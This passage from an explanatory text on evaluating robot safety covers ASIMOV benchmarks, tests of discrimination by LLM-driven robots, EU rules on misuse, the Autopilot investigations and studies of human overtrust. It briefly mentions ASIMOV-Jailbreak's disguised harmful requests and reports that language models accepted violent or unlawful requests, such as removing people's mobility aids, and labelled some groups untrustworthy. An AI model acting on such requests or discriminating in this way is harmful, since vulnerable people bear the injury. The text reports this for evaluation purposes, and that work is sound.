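The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average of the two conditions, so it is not comparable with the 83.6% that the model scored under normal conditions without a constitution. In those normal conditions, the best constitution added about four percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question. Without a constitution, the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it broke a rule.

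Even a perfect score would leave much uncertain. The questions about generated images use 1,311 instructions but only 50 images or contexts, so the answers are far from independent. Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote many of the questions it later answered, though GPT-4 Turbo did about as well on the injury questions. The score counts a needless refusal and a missed danger as equally bad, although refusing to cut a banana is a less serious mistake than cutting a hand.

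People's judgements are also an imperfect standard. In another demonstration, the model rejected cutting an egg because its constitution forbade harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues consider this a moral question on which people disagree, and recommend that people adapt constitutions to their own cultures.

### Later benchmarks

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and the limits of particular robot bodies. For example, a model may be told that its gripper is a simple clamp and then have to mark suitable objects in an image. The leading models of September 2025 all violated at least 30% of the constraints when they had to combine such limits with physics and visual cues. The figure is therefore a poor guide to robots in late 2026.

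In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to testing action. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests from the model that controls movement, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. But a robot that asked a confused patient to confirm every step might do well on a test of caution and still provide poor care. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends judging requests for help together with response time and the burden on people.

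A pass would also provide little evidence that a robot will follow the rules of a particular workplace. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because it does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A hospital might allow a robot to enter a ward but not to film there, and a general benchmark would not contain that rule.

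The newest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. The model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model released in July. 凤凰网 points out that the higher score is Argon's, not that of Gemini Robotics 2.5, which DeepMind announced at the same time. A buyer would need to know which models a robot uses before crediting it with that score.

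### Unfair and unlawful behaviour

Discrimination requires a different kind of test, one that compares decisions across people, because each decision may look reasonable by itself. A security robot that keeps its distance from one visitor may seem cautious. This is unfair if the robot approaches other visitors who differ from the first only in ethnicity or disability.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models to make decisions a robot might face, such as whom to trust, how close to stand and whom to rescue, and varied the description of the person. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". In separate tests with open-ended instructions, models accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful requests, including requests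 to take away people's mobility aids.

These findings show that the problem existed in the models tested, which are now old, but not how often a working robot would discriminate. A robot may infer someone's ethnicity from a face or an accent without ever receiving a written description of it, and a text-only test would miss this. A robot that treated all the listed groups equally could also still treat them badly, for example by being rude to everyone.

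### Tests on physical robots

*LEASH* goes further by testing what robots do. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on physical robots. The paper also presents a safety layer that can work with almost any model, and reports that the layer made robots safer in both settings.

If the tasks were a random sample of what a robot will face, then by the 3/n rule, passing all 13 physical tasks would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 20%, and passing all 92 simulated tasks with a rate of about 3%. But researchers choose such tasks deliberately to represent known hazards, so the results don't bound the failure rate in everyday use, and the tests are better for finding faults than for showing that none remain.

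Most of these tests also concern physical safety. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that methods for limiting unsafe movements do not by themselves show that a robot protects privacy, acts only with authorisation or handles its stored memories safely. A learned version of Ari could pass all of these tests and still tell a visitor what its user had said in private the day before.

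## Intended use, user error and foreseeable misuse

Tests of a robot's software usually specify in advance what the people around it will do, but real users lean on the robot, skip the manual and leave the robot with visitors. User validation compares people's actual use of the robot with its intended use. Standards have separate names for accidental and deliberate departures from intended use because manufacturers have to deal with them differently.

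### Standard definitions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines intended use as use that follows the manufacturer's instructions. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the instructions "but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, has almost the same definitions. So does ISO 14971, the standard for medical device risk management, as quoted by the Johner Institute. The wording is old, as the entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, cites a 1999 guide for writers of safety standards as its source.

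These definitions of misuse don't mention blame or intention, although the word sounds like an accusation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, equates such misuse with "expected use", which is a better name.

IEC 62366-1, a standard on the usability of medical devices, adds the idea of use error, which is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The US medical regulator's definition, in ACRP's *Device Use Error*, is narrower. Under it, the result has to be both unexpected by the user and at least potentially harmful, and a device failure can't be the only cause.

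The table applies these terms to Ari, the home assistant robot, along with two further kinds of use.

| Kind of use | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The user hears the medication reminder, takes the tablet and presses "taken". |
| Use error | The user means to press "remind me later" but presses "taken", the button beside it. Ari does not repeat the reminder, and the user misses the tablet. |
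| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | The user holds on to Ari's arm to get up from a chair. |
| Deliberate abuse | A relative secretly starts video calls in order to watch the user. |
| Beneficial unplanned use | A user recovering from a stroke practises speaking by answering the reminders. |

According to the IEC's summary of IEC 62366-1 (IEC, 2015), "normal use" consists of correct use and use errors. A manufacturer therefore has to treat pressing the wrong button as part of normal use and assess the risk. The standard's nearest term for deliberate abuse is "abnormal use". Its process can help identify abnormal use, but does not assess or reduce the risks.

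The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. The Johner Institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms because they are distracting. But this is easy to predict, so it also fits the definition of foreseeable misuse. Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* also points out a gap, which is accidental use by someone the product was never meant for. For example, a visiting grandchild might press "taken" on Ari's screen. The child hasn't deliberately broken any rule, and isn't one of the users whose errors the manufacturer studied.

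Unplanned uses can also be good. Guidance published by ÚNMZ, the Czech standards office, accepts that some uses beyond the intended one are not misuse. Evaluators would be wrong to record the stroke patient's conversations with Ari as a failure. However, nobody would have checked whether Ari's replies help or discourage someone relearning speech, so the manufacturer would need to assess this use before recommending it.

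An assessment of ethical harm has to cover more than normal use. Stahl, in *Pflegeroboter*, a 2018 book on care robots, reports that ethical risk assessment under BS 8611 includes unauthorised use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It would therefore cover the relative's secret video calls, even though Ari's designers never wanted them.

### What European law requires of manufacturers

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that already required manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse. Under the new regulation, they must include such misuse in their risk assessment and then reduce risks in a fixed order:

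1. Remove the hazard through design or, if that is impossible, minimise the risk.
2. Add protective measures against the risks that remain.
3. Tell users about any risks left over, and about any training they need.

A warning is therefore the last resort. BSI's consumer brochure on care robots has an example of the preferred approach. A robot that carries people should make sure that its passenger is seated correctly before it moves, which works even if the passenger has never seen the manual.

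Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. Instructions for non-professional users must suit the education and understanding that a manufacturer can reasonably expect them to have. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

These rules cover only part of what BS 8611 calls ethical harm, because the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of "injury or damage to health". A robot that embarrassed its user in front of visitors would probably fall outside that definition. The regulation also excludes many household appliances, so Ari's manufacturer would first have to find out whether a home robot counts as one.

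The EU's AI Act is broader because it also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy. Its rules on risk management, in *Article 9* (European Commission), apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Providers of these systems must evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and prefer design changes to warnings, as under the Machinery Regulation. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

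The drafting leaves some doubt about whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse. One paragraph requires measures against the risks that providers identify for the intended purpose, but does not mention misuse. A later paragraph on choosing measures refers to both kinds of risk. It makes more sense to read the requirement as covering both, since there would be little point in evaluating a risk that nobody had to reduce.

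White & Case, a law firm that advises businesses, complains in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse does not make clear whose intentions count. The Act answers this in its definition of intended purpose, given in the European Commission's *Article 3* as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. It is harder to determine how common or obvious a behaviour has to be before it is "readily predictable", and neither law gives a threshold.

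The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. It also moved the rules for AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. The dates are now as follows:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including its duties on misuse | 20 January 2027 |
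| AI Act's high-risk rules for a list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent rules for high-risk AI in machinery, which the European Commission still has to write | By 2 August 2028 |

Few robots will come under the machinery rules for high-risk AI at first. The *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, explains that the AI must affect safety and the machine must belong to a category subject to outside assessment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, adds that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

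Ari might also come under the AI Act because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes emotion recognition, and Ari judges from a person's face whether they are lonely. If that counts as emotion recognition, then from December 2027 Ari's manufacturer would have to evaluate foreseeable misuse of this function, whether or not Ari is legally a machine.

### Drivers who stopped paying attention

Few robots have been in homes long enough to show how these categories work in practice. Partly automated cars have a much fuller record, although the Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed but requires constant supervision, which many drivers did not provide.

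The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after a driver using it died in Florida in 2016. It closed the case in early 2017 without identifying a defect trend. Tesla's cars checked for hands on the steering wheel, and the company had added a "strike out" rule that switched Autopilot off for the rest of a journey if the driver ignored alerts. NHTSA noted that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

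The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, was more critical when it reported on the same crash later in 2017, finding that monitoring the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged. In 2020 it reported on a fatal crash in California, in which Autopilot steered a car into a highway barrier while the driver was probably playing a game on his phone. The board blamed the system's limitations and the driver's overreliance on Autopilot, and named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor.

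A hand on the wheel is a poor proxy for attention. Fortune (2022) quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith as saying that drivers can easily keep a hand there and be "completely disengaged from driving". By then NHTSA was investigating again, and its investigators wrote that a driver's misuse of the system did not necessarily rule out a defect in it.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars, nearly all its cars on US roads, to update their software. NHTSA reports that Tesla concluded that Autopilot's controls may in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

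NHTSA closed its second investigation in 2024. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and concluded that this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Such misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. According to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*, drivers in 78 crashes had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard.

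The investigation covered 956 crashes, and press reports differ about its findings. Quartz attributes 467 of the crashes to software that did too little to keep drivers attentive. But NHTSA, as quoted by InsideEVs, sorts those 467 into three categories and describes only one as collisions that an attentive driver had time to respond to. These figures don't give a rate of misuse because they exclude journeys that ended safely.

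Quartz also reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, after cars with the updated software crashed and the agency's early tests raised concerns. A team that changes a design to prevent misuse has to study users again, since the change may not alter their behaviour.

Juries have reached different verdicts on Tesla's responsibility for crashes blamed on Autopilot. In October 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla of responsibility for a fatal crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot looked away to find his phone, and his car killed a woman and seriously injured her companion. Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to him and one-third to Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243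 million, mostly as punishment. The second verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver was plainly at fault, though neither verdict settles who is responsible for other crashes.

### The argument from clear instructions

Manufacturers often argue that they are not responsible for what people do against instructions. Suppose that the manual for RoboTed, the imaginary teddy bear, tells parents never to leave the house while using child-minder mode. Two parents go out anyway, and their child is hurt. The argument would be:

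1. The manufacturer clearly told users not to use the robot in this way.
2. The users were able to understand and follow the instruction.
3. They disregarded it, and this caused the harm.
4. When people cause harm by disregarding an instruction they could have followed, they alone are responsible.
5. The manufacturer is therefore not responsible.

Marketing can undermine premise 1. If an advertisement showed RoboTed watching over a child while her parents had dinner in a restaurant, it would contradict the manual, and more people would see the advertisement than the manual. A product's name can have a similar effect. Engadget reports that NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" as misleading because it could lead drivers to believe that the software was in full control.

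The two European laws would classify the restaurant case differently. The AI Act counts sales materials as evidence of the intended purpose, so leaving the child with RoboTed could be part of its intended use. Under the Machinery Regulation, only the instructions determine the intended use, so the parents would still be misusing RoboTed, and the manufacturer would have broken the separate rule on sales literature. The AI Act's approach is better for user validation, because people form their expectations from everything a company tells them.

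Premise 2 fails for anyone who cannot read or remember the instruction. RoboTed's main user is a small child, and some of Ari's users may have dementia. It can also fail for capable adults if the instruction requires something people do badly. The Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", but Autopilot required much the same of drivers. Most people find it hard to watch a road attentively for an hour while the car appears to need no help, however clear the manual is.

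The parents who left their child with RoboTed disregarded the instruction, so premise 3 is partly true. But a harmful event can have more than one cause. The parents might have stayed at home if they had not been able to watch, listen and speak through the bear from anywhere. The manufacturer could have limited child-minder mode to phones on the home Wi-Fi network. If a cheap design change would have prevented the harm, the failure to make it was also a cause.

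Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because responsibility can be shared. If the manufacturer sells 50,000 bears and a trial suggests that one family in 200 will use them as babysitters, it can expect about 250 families to do so. The parents are to blame for their own decisions, but only the manufacturer can predict the total and reduce it for everyone at once. The order of measures in both European laws reflects this advantage.

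### What manufacturers can fairly say in reply

Users still have duties. The drivers in the Autopilot cases were licensed adults who had agreed to supervise a heavy vehicle, and they endangered people who had not agreed to the risk. If manufacturers took all the blame, users would also have less reason to be careful.

Some people will defeat any safeguard. InsideEVs reports that drivers of older Teslas could wedge an orange into the steering wheel to imitate the pressure of a hand. Someone who does this understands the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel and deliberately evades it. The AI Act allows for the limits of safeguards by covering only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information.

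Safeguards can also reduce privacy or block good uses. A camera that watches the driver's eyes measures attention better than a steering-wheel sensor, but it intrudes more on the driver's privacy. To make sure that parents stay at home, RoboTed would have to track where they are, which adds another privacy hazard to a toy that already has several. If Ari ignored all speech except a few set answers, it would be harder to misuse, but the stroke patient could no longer practise with it.

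Clear instructions therefore excuse a manufacturer only under certain conditions. If a capable adult deliberately defeats a safeguard, the manufacturer can reasonably deny responsibility, provided it has removed the risks it could remove at an acceptable cost, checked that real users understand the remaining instructions, and advertised the robot consistently with them. Even then, the defence can stop applying once a form of misuse becomes well known. The first driver to wedge an orange in the steering wheel may have surprised Tesla's engineers, but once the trick was widely known it was readily predictable human behaviour, and the company changed its later models to prevent it.

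## Testing whether people use a robot as intended

A manufacturer that waits for the public to reveal a form of misuse, such as the orange in the steering wheel, learns about it after people are already at risk. A team doing user validation looks for misuse earlier by giving the robot to a sample of people and watching what they do.

### How to build a study

Ari's medication reminder can serve as an example. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, warn that a person with dementia could take an overdose if a faulty robot repeated the reminder for the same dose. Ari's designers could test for this as follows:

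1. Write down what users should do before collecting any results. When Ari repeats a reminder, the user should check the tablet box and not take a second tablet.
2. Recruit people like the eventual users. Here that means older people who take daily medicines, including some with poor sight or a poor memory.
3. Set a task that tempts people to depart from the intended use. Ari could repeat the reminder 20 minutes later, while the participant is busy making tea. The tablets would be harmless dummies.
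4. Record what participants do, then ask them why. Counting the tablets left in the box shows whether anyone took a second one. An interview may show whether they forgot the first tablet or assumed that Ari knew better.
5. Compare the results with a pass level set at the start, such as no second tablets among 60 people.
6. If the design fails, change it and test again with new participants, since the first group now know that Ari can be wrong.

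The team has to set the pass level before the test because, after two years of work on Ari, it will be tempted to call three double doses in 60 acceptable. The level should also depend on how serious the harm would be. The same team might reasonably accept one participant in ten doing a stretching exercise badly.

Manufacturers of medical devices already work in a similar way. Under the usability standard IEC 62366-1, they run "formative" evaluations while the design can still change, and a "summative" evaluation of the finished user interface. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance recommends that the summative evaluation include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, or 30 in total for a device used by both patients and nurses. Participants receive only the training that real users would get, then attempt the tasks in which an error could cause serious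 harm. Observers record errors, near misses and difficulties, and ask participants what caused them.

The guidance sets no percentage that a device must reach. Instead, manufacturers examine each serious error and decide whether a design change would reduce the risk. This makes sense for rare, dangerous errors, but poor results are easier to excuse than they would be with a number fixed in advance. Such tests also mostly concern whether people can perform a task correctly. Ari's designers also need to know whether people who can check the tablet box will bother to do so after a robot has told them to take a tablet.

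### The faulty robot and the orange juice

The best-known evidence on this kind of deference comes from the University of Hertfordshire's robot house. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people, aged 19 to 60, to visit an imaginary friend for lunch. The friend was out, so each participant dealt with the friend's robot. The robot worked correctly in one condition, while in the other it sometimes carried out the wrong command or drove in the wrong direction.

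The robot then made four odd requests. It asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and finally log in to the friend's account with a password it gave them.

Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but its faults made little difference to their willingness to do what it asked. This is a strong reason to measure behaviour as well as opinions. A team that used only a questionnaire would have concluded that people notice when a robot is faulty and would be cautious around it.

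The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions, but this figure appears to be a share of requests. No whole number of the 40 participants gives 89.4%, while 143 of the 160 requests does. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, reports that 27 of the 40 poured the juice on the plant. If both figures are right, 13 of the 17 refusals concerned the plant, and people agreed to the other three requests 116 times out of 120. That would fit Salem and colleagues' finding that compliance depended on the type of task, for example on whether its effects could be undone.

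Booth, Tompkin and colleagues' *Piggybacking Robots* (2017) states that nobody in the experiment breached digital privacy. This is hard to reconcile with Salem and colleagues' own account, which mentions breaches of privacy. It also conflicts with the university's figure, because if all 40 people had refused to log in, compliance could not have exceeded 75%.

### The staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would defer to a robot in an apparent emergency. Each of 26 participants followed a robot to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing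 to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot. The researchers then tested worse failures in smaller exploratory studies, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In some of these, the robot broke down before the emergency, and an experimenter told participants that it had. In others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

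The main result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it sounds. The robot was pointing to an exit, and smoke filled the corridor that people had used earlier. Washburn and colleagues report that only a third of participants noticed the doorway they had entered through, so many may not have known they had an alternative. According to Booth and colleagues, several participants said they followed the robot because of its illuminated sign, which read "Emergency Guide Robot". If the robot had been reliable, its designers would have wanted people to follow it for that reason. The dark room result is better evidence of overtrust, although it comes from fewer people.

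Realism also affected the outcome. The Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that in earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A team that tested an evacuation robot only in simulation might therefore have expected people to ignore a faulty one.

### A robot that contradicts the user's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a situation much closer to Ari's. In an online study, they showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot that serves a whole family. The robot tells a user that it is 4 pm and time to take some medication, but the user remembers it being due at 5 pm. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants (64%) said they would take the medication at 4 pm, 53 said they would take it at 5 pm, one said they would not take it, and nine gave another answer.

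People's choices varied with what they thought had caused the disagreement. The table gives the four most common explanations.

| Most likely explanation, according to the participant | Participants | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made some other mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The clocks or the time zone had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| The robot was faulty or had wrong information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
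| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

In half of the videos, the robot explained itself and showed its records when the user questioned the time. This cut the share of participants who blamed the user from 50% to 22%, and raised the share who suspected that another person had made changes from 5% to 35%. But it had no significant effect on which time participants chose. If Ari also explained itself and showed its records, its users might understand a mistaken reminder better but obey it just as often.

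Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a tendency to overtrust. The clearest cases are the 28 people who suspected a fault or someone else's interference and chose the robot's time anyway. It was fairly sensible for the others to believe the robot, because memory is unreliable and participants had only a fictional user's memory to go on. The safest response would have been to check the prescription, but the questionnaire did not list this, so anyone who thought of it had to choose "other".

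### Contrary results

People sometimes ignore robots or fail to understand them. Washburn and colleagues asked students in a university library to follow a robot and deliver packages from it. On one route, the last stop was an emergency exit with a sign warning of an alarm. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited in front of it for a minute. All three people who saw it nudge the door thought the robot was malfunctioning.

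This is weak evidence against overtrust because the robot only beeped and never asked anyone to open the door. The experiment does suggest that a robot's speech can distract people from their surroundings. On another route, the robot stopped beside a similar emergency exit. Six of the 14 individuals or groups who heard only beeps noticed the exit, but none of the six who heard the robot speak did. With such small numbers, the difference could be due to chance.

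Booth and colleagues tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. They placed a remotely operated robot outside Harvard dormitories, where signs told residents not to let strangers in, and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Most of the participants who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb still let it in.

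The figure of 3 in 16 shows that deference is far from automatic. But a team that tested only lone residents with an undisguised robot would have badly underestimated the security risk.

Not every study has found that faults lower people's opinions of a robot. Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, had people build a toy racing car with a factory robot that sometimes missed a part or gave wrong instructions. Unlike in the Hertfordshire house, the errors did not significantly affect how people rated the robot's trustworthiness, or even its competence. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a student replication of the Hertfordshire experiment by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, also found no significant difference in trust, but it had a very small sample and included no comparably risky requests.

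In many of these experiments, a hidden person controlled the robot. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that this conceals the delays and misheard words that real users face. They ran a pilot study in which a small robot, working without an operator, helped people solve puzzles. People trusted the robot more when it offered help and encouragement unprompted, although they were not reliably more accurate at the puzzles. A more sociable Ari might likewise gain trust without giving better reminders.

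### Why people comply

Suppose a participant pours orange juice into a plant. She may believe that the robot knows something she doesn't, which would be overtrust. She may also be obeying the experimenter, being polite or enjoying how odd the task is.

Salem and colleagues looked for such motives in their participants' written explanations. Twenty-six of the 40 described following instructions without much thought, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Eight mentioned being in an experiment or said they would not normally act this way, and six expressed regret. The researchers did not ask directly about the experiment's influence, so they suspect it affected more than eight people. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and some mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

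In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people why they would comply with a robot's requests, without suggesting trust as the answer. In one of their three studies, 50 people considered three requests from an unfamiliar robot. 94% said they would follow it to an assembly point during a fire alarm. Only 26% said they would give it their identity document, and 32% said they would unplug another robot's internet cable if told that it had malfunctioned.

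Many of the reasons had little to do with the robot's reliability. One person who would follow the robot in a fire wrote, "my only option is to follow". Participants in another of the studies invented a role for the robot, such as checking visitors for security, or compared it with robots in *Star Wars*. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that compliance indicates trust only if people feel they face a risk and have a choice. By that standard, the request for an identity document is a better test of trust than following the robot in a fire.

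Their objection to the staged fire is good, but their own evidence comes from people predicting what they would do, and such predictions depend heavily on presentation. When a different group watched videos of the robots, between 66% and 88% said they would unplug the cable, depending on which robot asked.

Evidence on robots' authority over people is mixed. In Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young's *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (2015), about half of participants continued a tedious task on a robot's orders after saying they wanted to stop, and the robot's perceived authority seemed to matter more than its body. But Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which 32 people were more willing to accept help from a robot presented as a person's assistant than from one presented as being in charge.

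Researchers can design experiments to separate some of these motives. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants finished a computer task and were told that the experiment was over. While they waited for their course credits, a robot came in and asked them to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. Making the request after the announced end of the experiment reduces the pressure to obey the experimenter, but not the pressure to be polite. Having a person make the same request of other participants would help researchers account for politeness. If people poured juice into the plant just as often when a human stranger asked, researchers would learn little about robots in particular.

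A manufacturer does not need to rule out every motive other than trust. A user who takes a second tablet out of politeness to Ari has still taken a double dose, and may be just as polite at home. The manufacturer does need to rule out obedience to the experimenter, because no experimenter will be present at home.

Knowing users' motives also helps designers choose a remedy. A user who thinks Ari is never wrong needs to learn about its limits, while one who feels unable to refuse may need a button marked "I have already taken it".

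### Small samples and short visits

A small study can easily miss rare misuse. If none of 30 participants misuses a robot, the true misuse rate could still be near 10%, by the 3/n rule. If one family in 200 would use RoboTed, the imaginary teddy bear, as a babysitter, a study of 30 families would have an 86% chance of including no such family.

Small studies are much better at finding common problems. An error that one user in ten would make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 participants. A team can therefore use several small rounds of testing to improve the design and save the large sample for the final version. It cannot simply combine the results from all the rounds, because participants in earlier rounds used a different design.

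A short visit can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate how readily people will rely on a robot at home. Some of Salem and colleagues' participants said they would have done anything the robot asked because the experience was so new to them, and that novelty should fade at home. But someone who has received 200 correct reminders from Ari may stop checking the tablet box, and an afternoon in a laboratory can't reproduce that habit.

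Longer studies are rare and small. *A matter of consequences* reports a study of six people who met a robot repeatedly over three weeks, and another of 154 people who responded to an interactive storyboard. Errors damaged trust more when they were severe or came at the beginning. This suggests that users might forgive a mistake too easily if Ari made its first one after a year of good service, though a three-week study of six people cannot establish that.

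A manufacturer could combine a laboratory test of 60 people with a six-month trial in ten homes. The home trial would be too small to give a useful rate, but it could reveal habits that nobody had thought to test.

Dangerous situations are harder to study, whether the study is short or long. A review board is unlikely to approve a study that puts people at real risk, and participants may feel safe because they know a university is running it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual system built partly because staged evacuations are difficult to run. The system would make trials easier to repeat, but people wearing a headset also know they are not in danger.

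### People with dementia and young children

Most of the volunteers in the staged fire were college students, and nobody in the Hertfordshire house was over 60, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how an 85-year-old with dementia would respond to Ari. She might take a second tablet because she has forgotten the first, even if she doesn't especially trust robots. Telling her that Ari can be wrong would then do little good, but a dispenser that releases one tablet a day might prevent the second dose.

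The study needs to include such people if the robot is for them. Researchers can ask someone with legal authority for permission and check that the participant is willing on the day. They can then stop if she becomes distressed. They have to keep her real medicines separate from the dummy tablets and make sure the test does not disturb her usual routine.

To test RoboTed, a researcher could have a child play with the bear while a parent listens from the next room, then ask the child who could hear her. Parents also need their own test tasks, because they decide whether to leave the house. Carers are users of Ari for the same reason.

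### Informed consent

Participants should know what they are agreeing to, but if researchers say they are watching for second tablets, participants will take more care with tablets than they otherwise would. The volunteers in the staged fire did not know the study's true purpose. Salem and colleagues would like studies of people who do not know they are taking part, but say these could not get ethical approval.

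Booth and colleagues came close to such a study at Harvard by asking for consent afterwards. They sometimes had to run after people who had avoided the door because of the robot. People could refuse to be included, but by then some had already worried about a bomb.

Ari's designers have an easier option. They can tell participants beforehand that Ari may make mistakes, without saying when or which ones, and explain everything at the end. The warning would probably make people more alert than they would be at home, so the results might be too favourable. This matters less if the finished product gives users the same warning just as prominently.

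Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that robots that smile, hesitate or hold someone's gaze can set off social responses that people may be unable to resist, even when they know how the robot works. In one of their examples, researchers who ran a session with a humanoid robot and an autistic child had noted a risk of "permanent attachment". Even if a parent understands that risk and signs a consent form, the child may still become attached.

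Consent is still necessary, because it lets people refuse or withdraw. Researchers also have to reduce the risk themselves, for example by keeping sessions short and planning how to take the robot away.

### What a good result supports

Suppose 60 people over 70 who live alone and don't have dementia try the final version of Ari. Ari repeats a reminder once, and nobody takes a second tablet. If the participants are representative, the designers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such people would take a second tablet in this situation.

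The claim covers these users, this task and this version of Ari. It does not extend to people with dementia, to a third reminder or to users who have relied on Ari for a year. Correcting a spelling mistake on a help screen would hardly affect the claim, but a warmer and more persuasive voice could, so the designers would need to retest Ari after that change.

Even within those limits, the result may not be good enough. If 10,000 such people owned Ari and it repeated a reminder to each once, a rate just under 5% would mean nearly 500 double doses. That might be tolerable for a vitamin tablet, but if the drug is dangerous at twice the dose, the manufacturer should fit a dispenser that will not release a second tablet, and then test whether people find a way around it.

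## Checking a robot while it operates

A good test result can stop applying once Ari is in someone's home. The user may move in with her daughter, where Ari encounters visitors every day. An update may change how Ari recognises faces, and the user may gradually stop checking the tablet box. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reports the standard's advice that designers and operators of robots that learn should be able to identify changes in each robot.

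Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, and users don't tell the manufacturer when their habits change. Engineers therefore also need ways to check robots in use.

### Detecting a breach and preventing one

Runtime verification compares a robot's behaviour with its requirements while it operates, and reports any breach. Runtime enforcement also changes the behaviour to prevent or correct a breach. Suppose Ari must not name a medicine while a visitor is within earshot. A verification monitor would report that Ari had named one, while an enforcer would hold the sentence back until the visitor left.

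Detecting a problem is enough when someone can still correct it. Farrell and colleagues report that runtime monitors in the project on catching space debris detected faults that engineers had introduced on purpose. Detection is less useful for privacy, because a visitor who has heard a diagnosis will still know it after the breach is detected.

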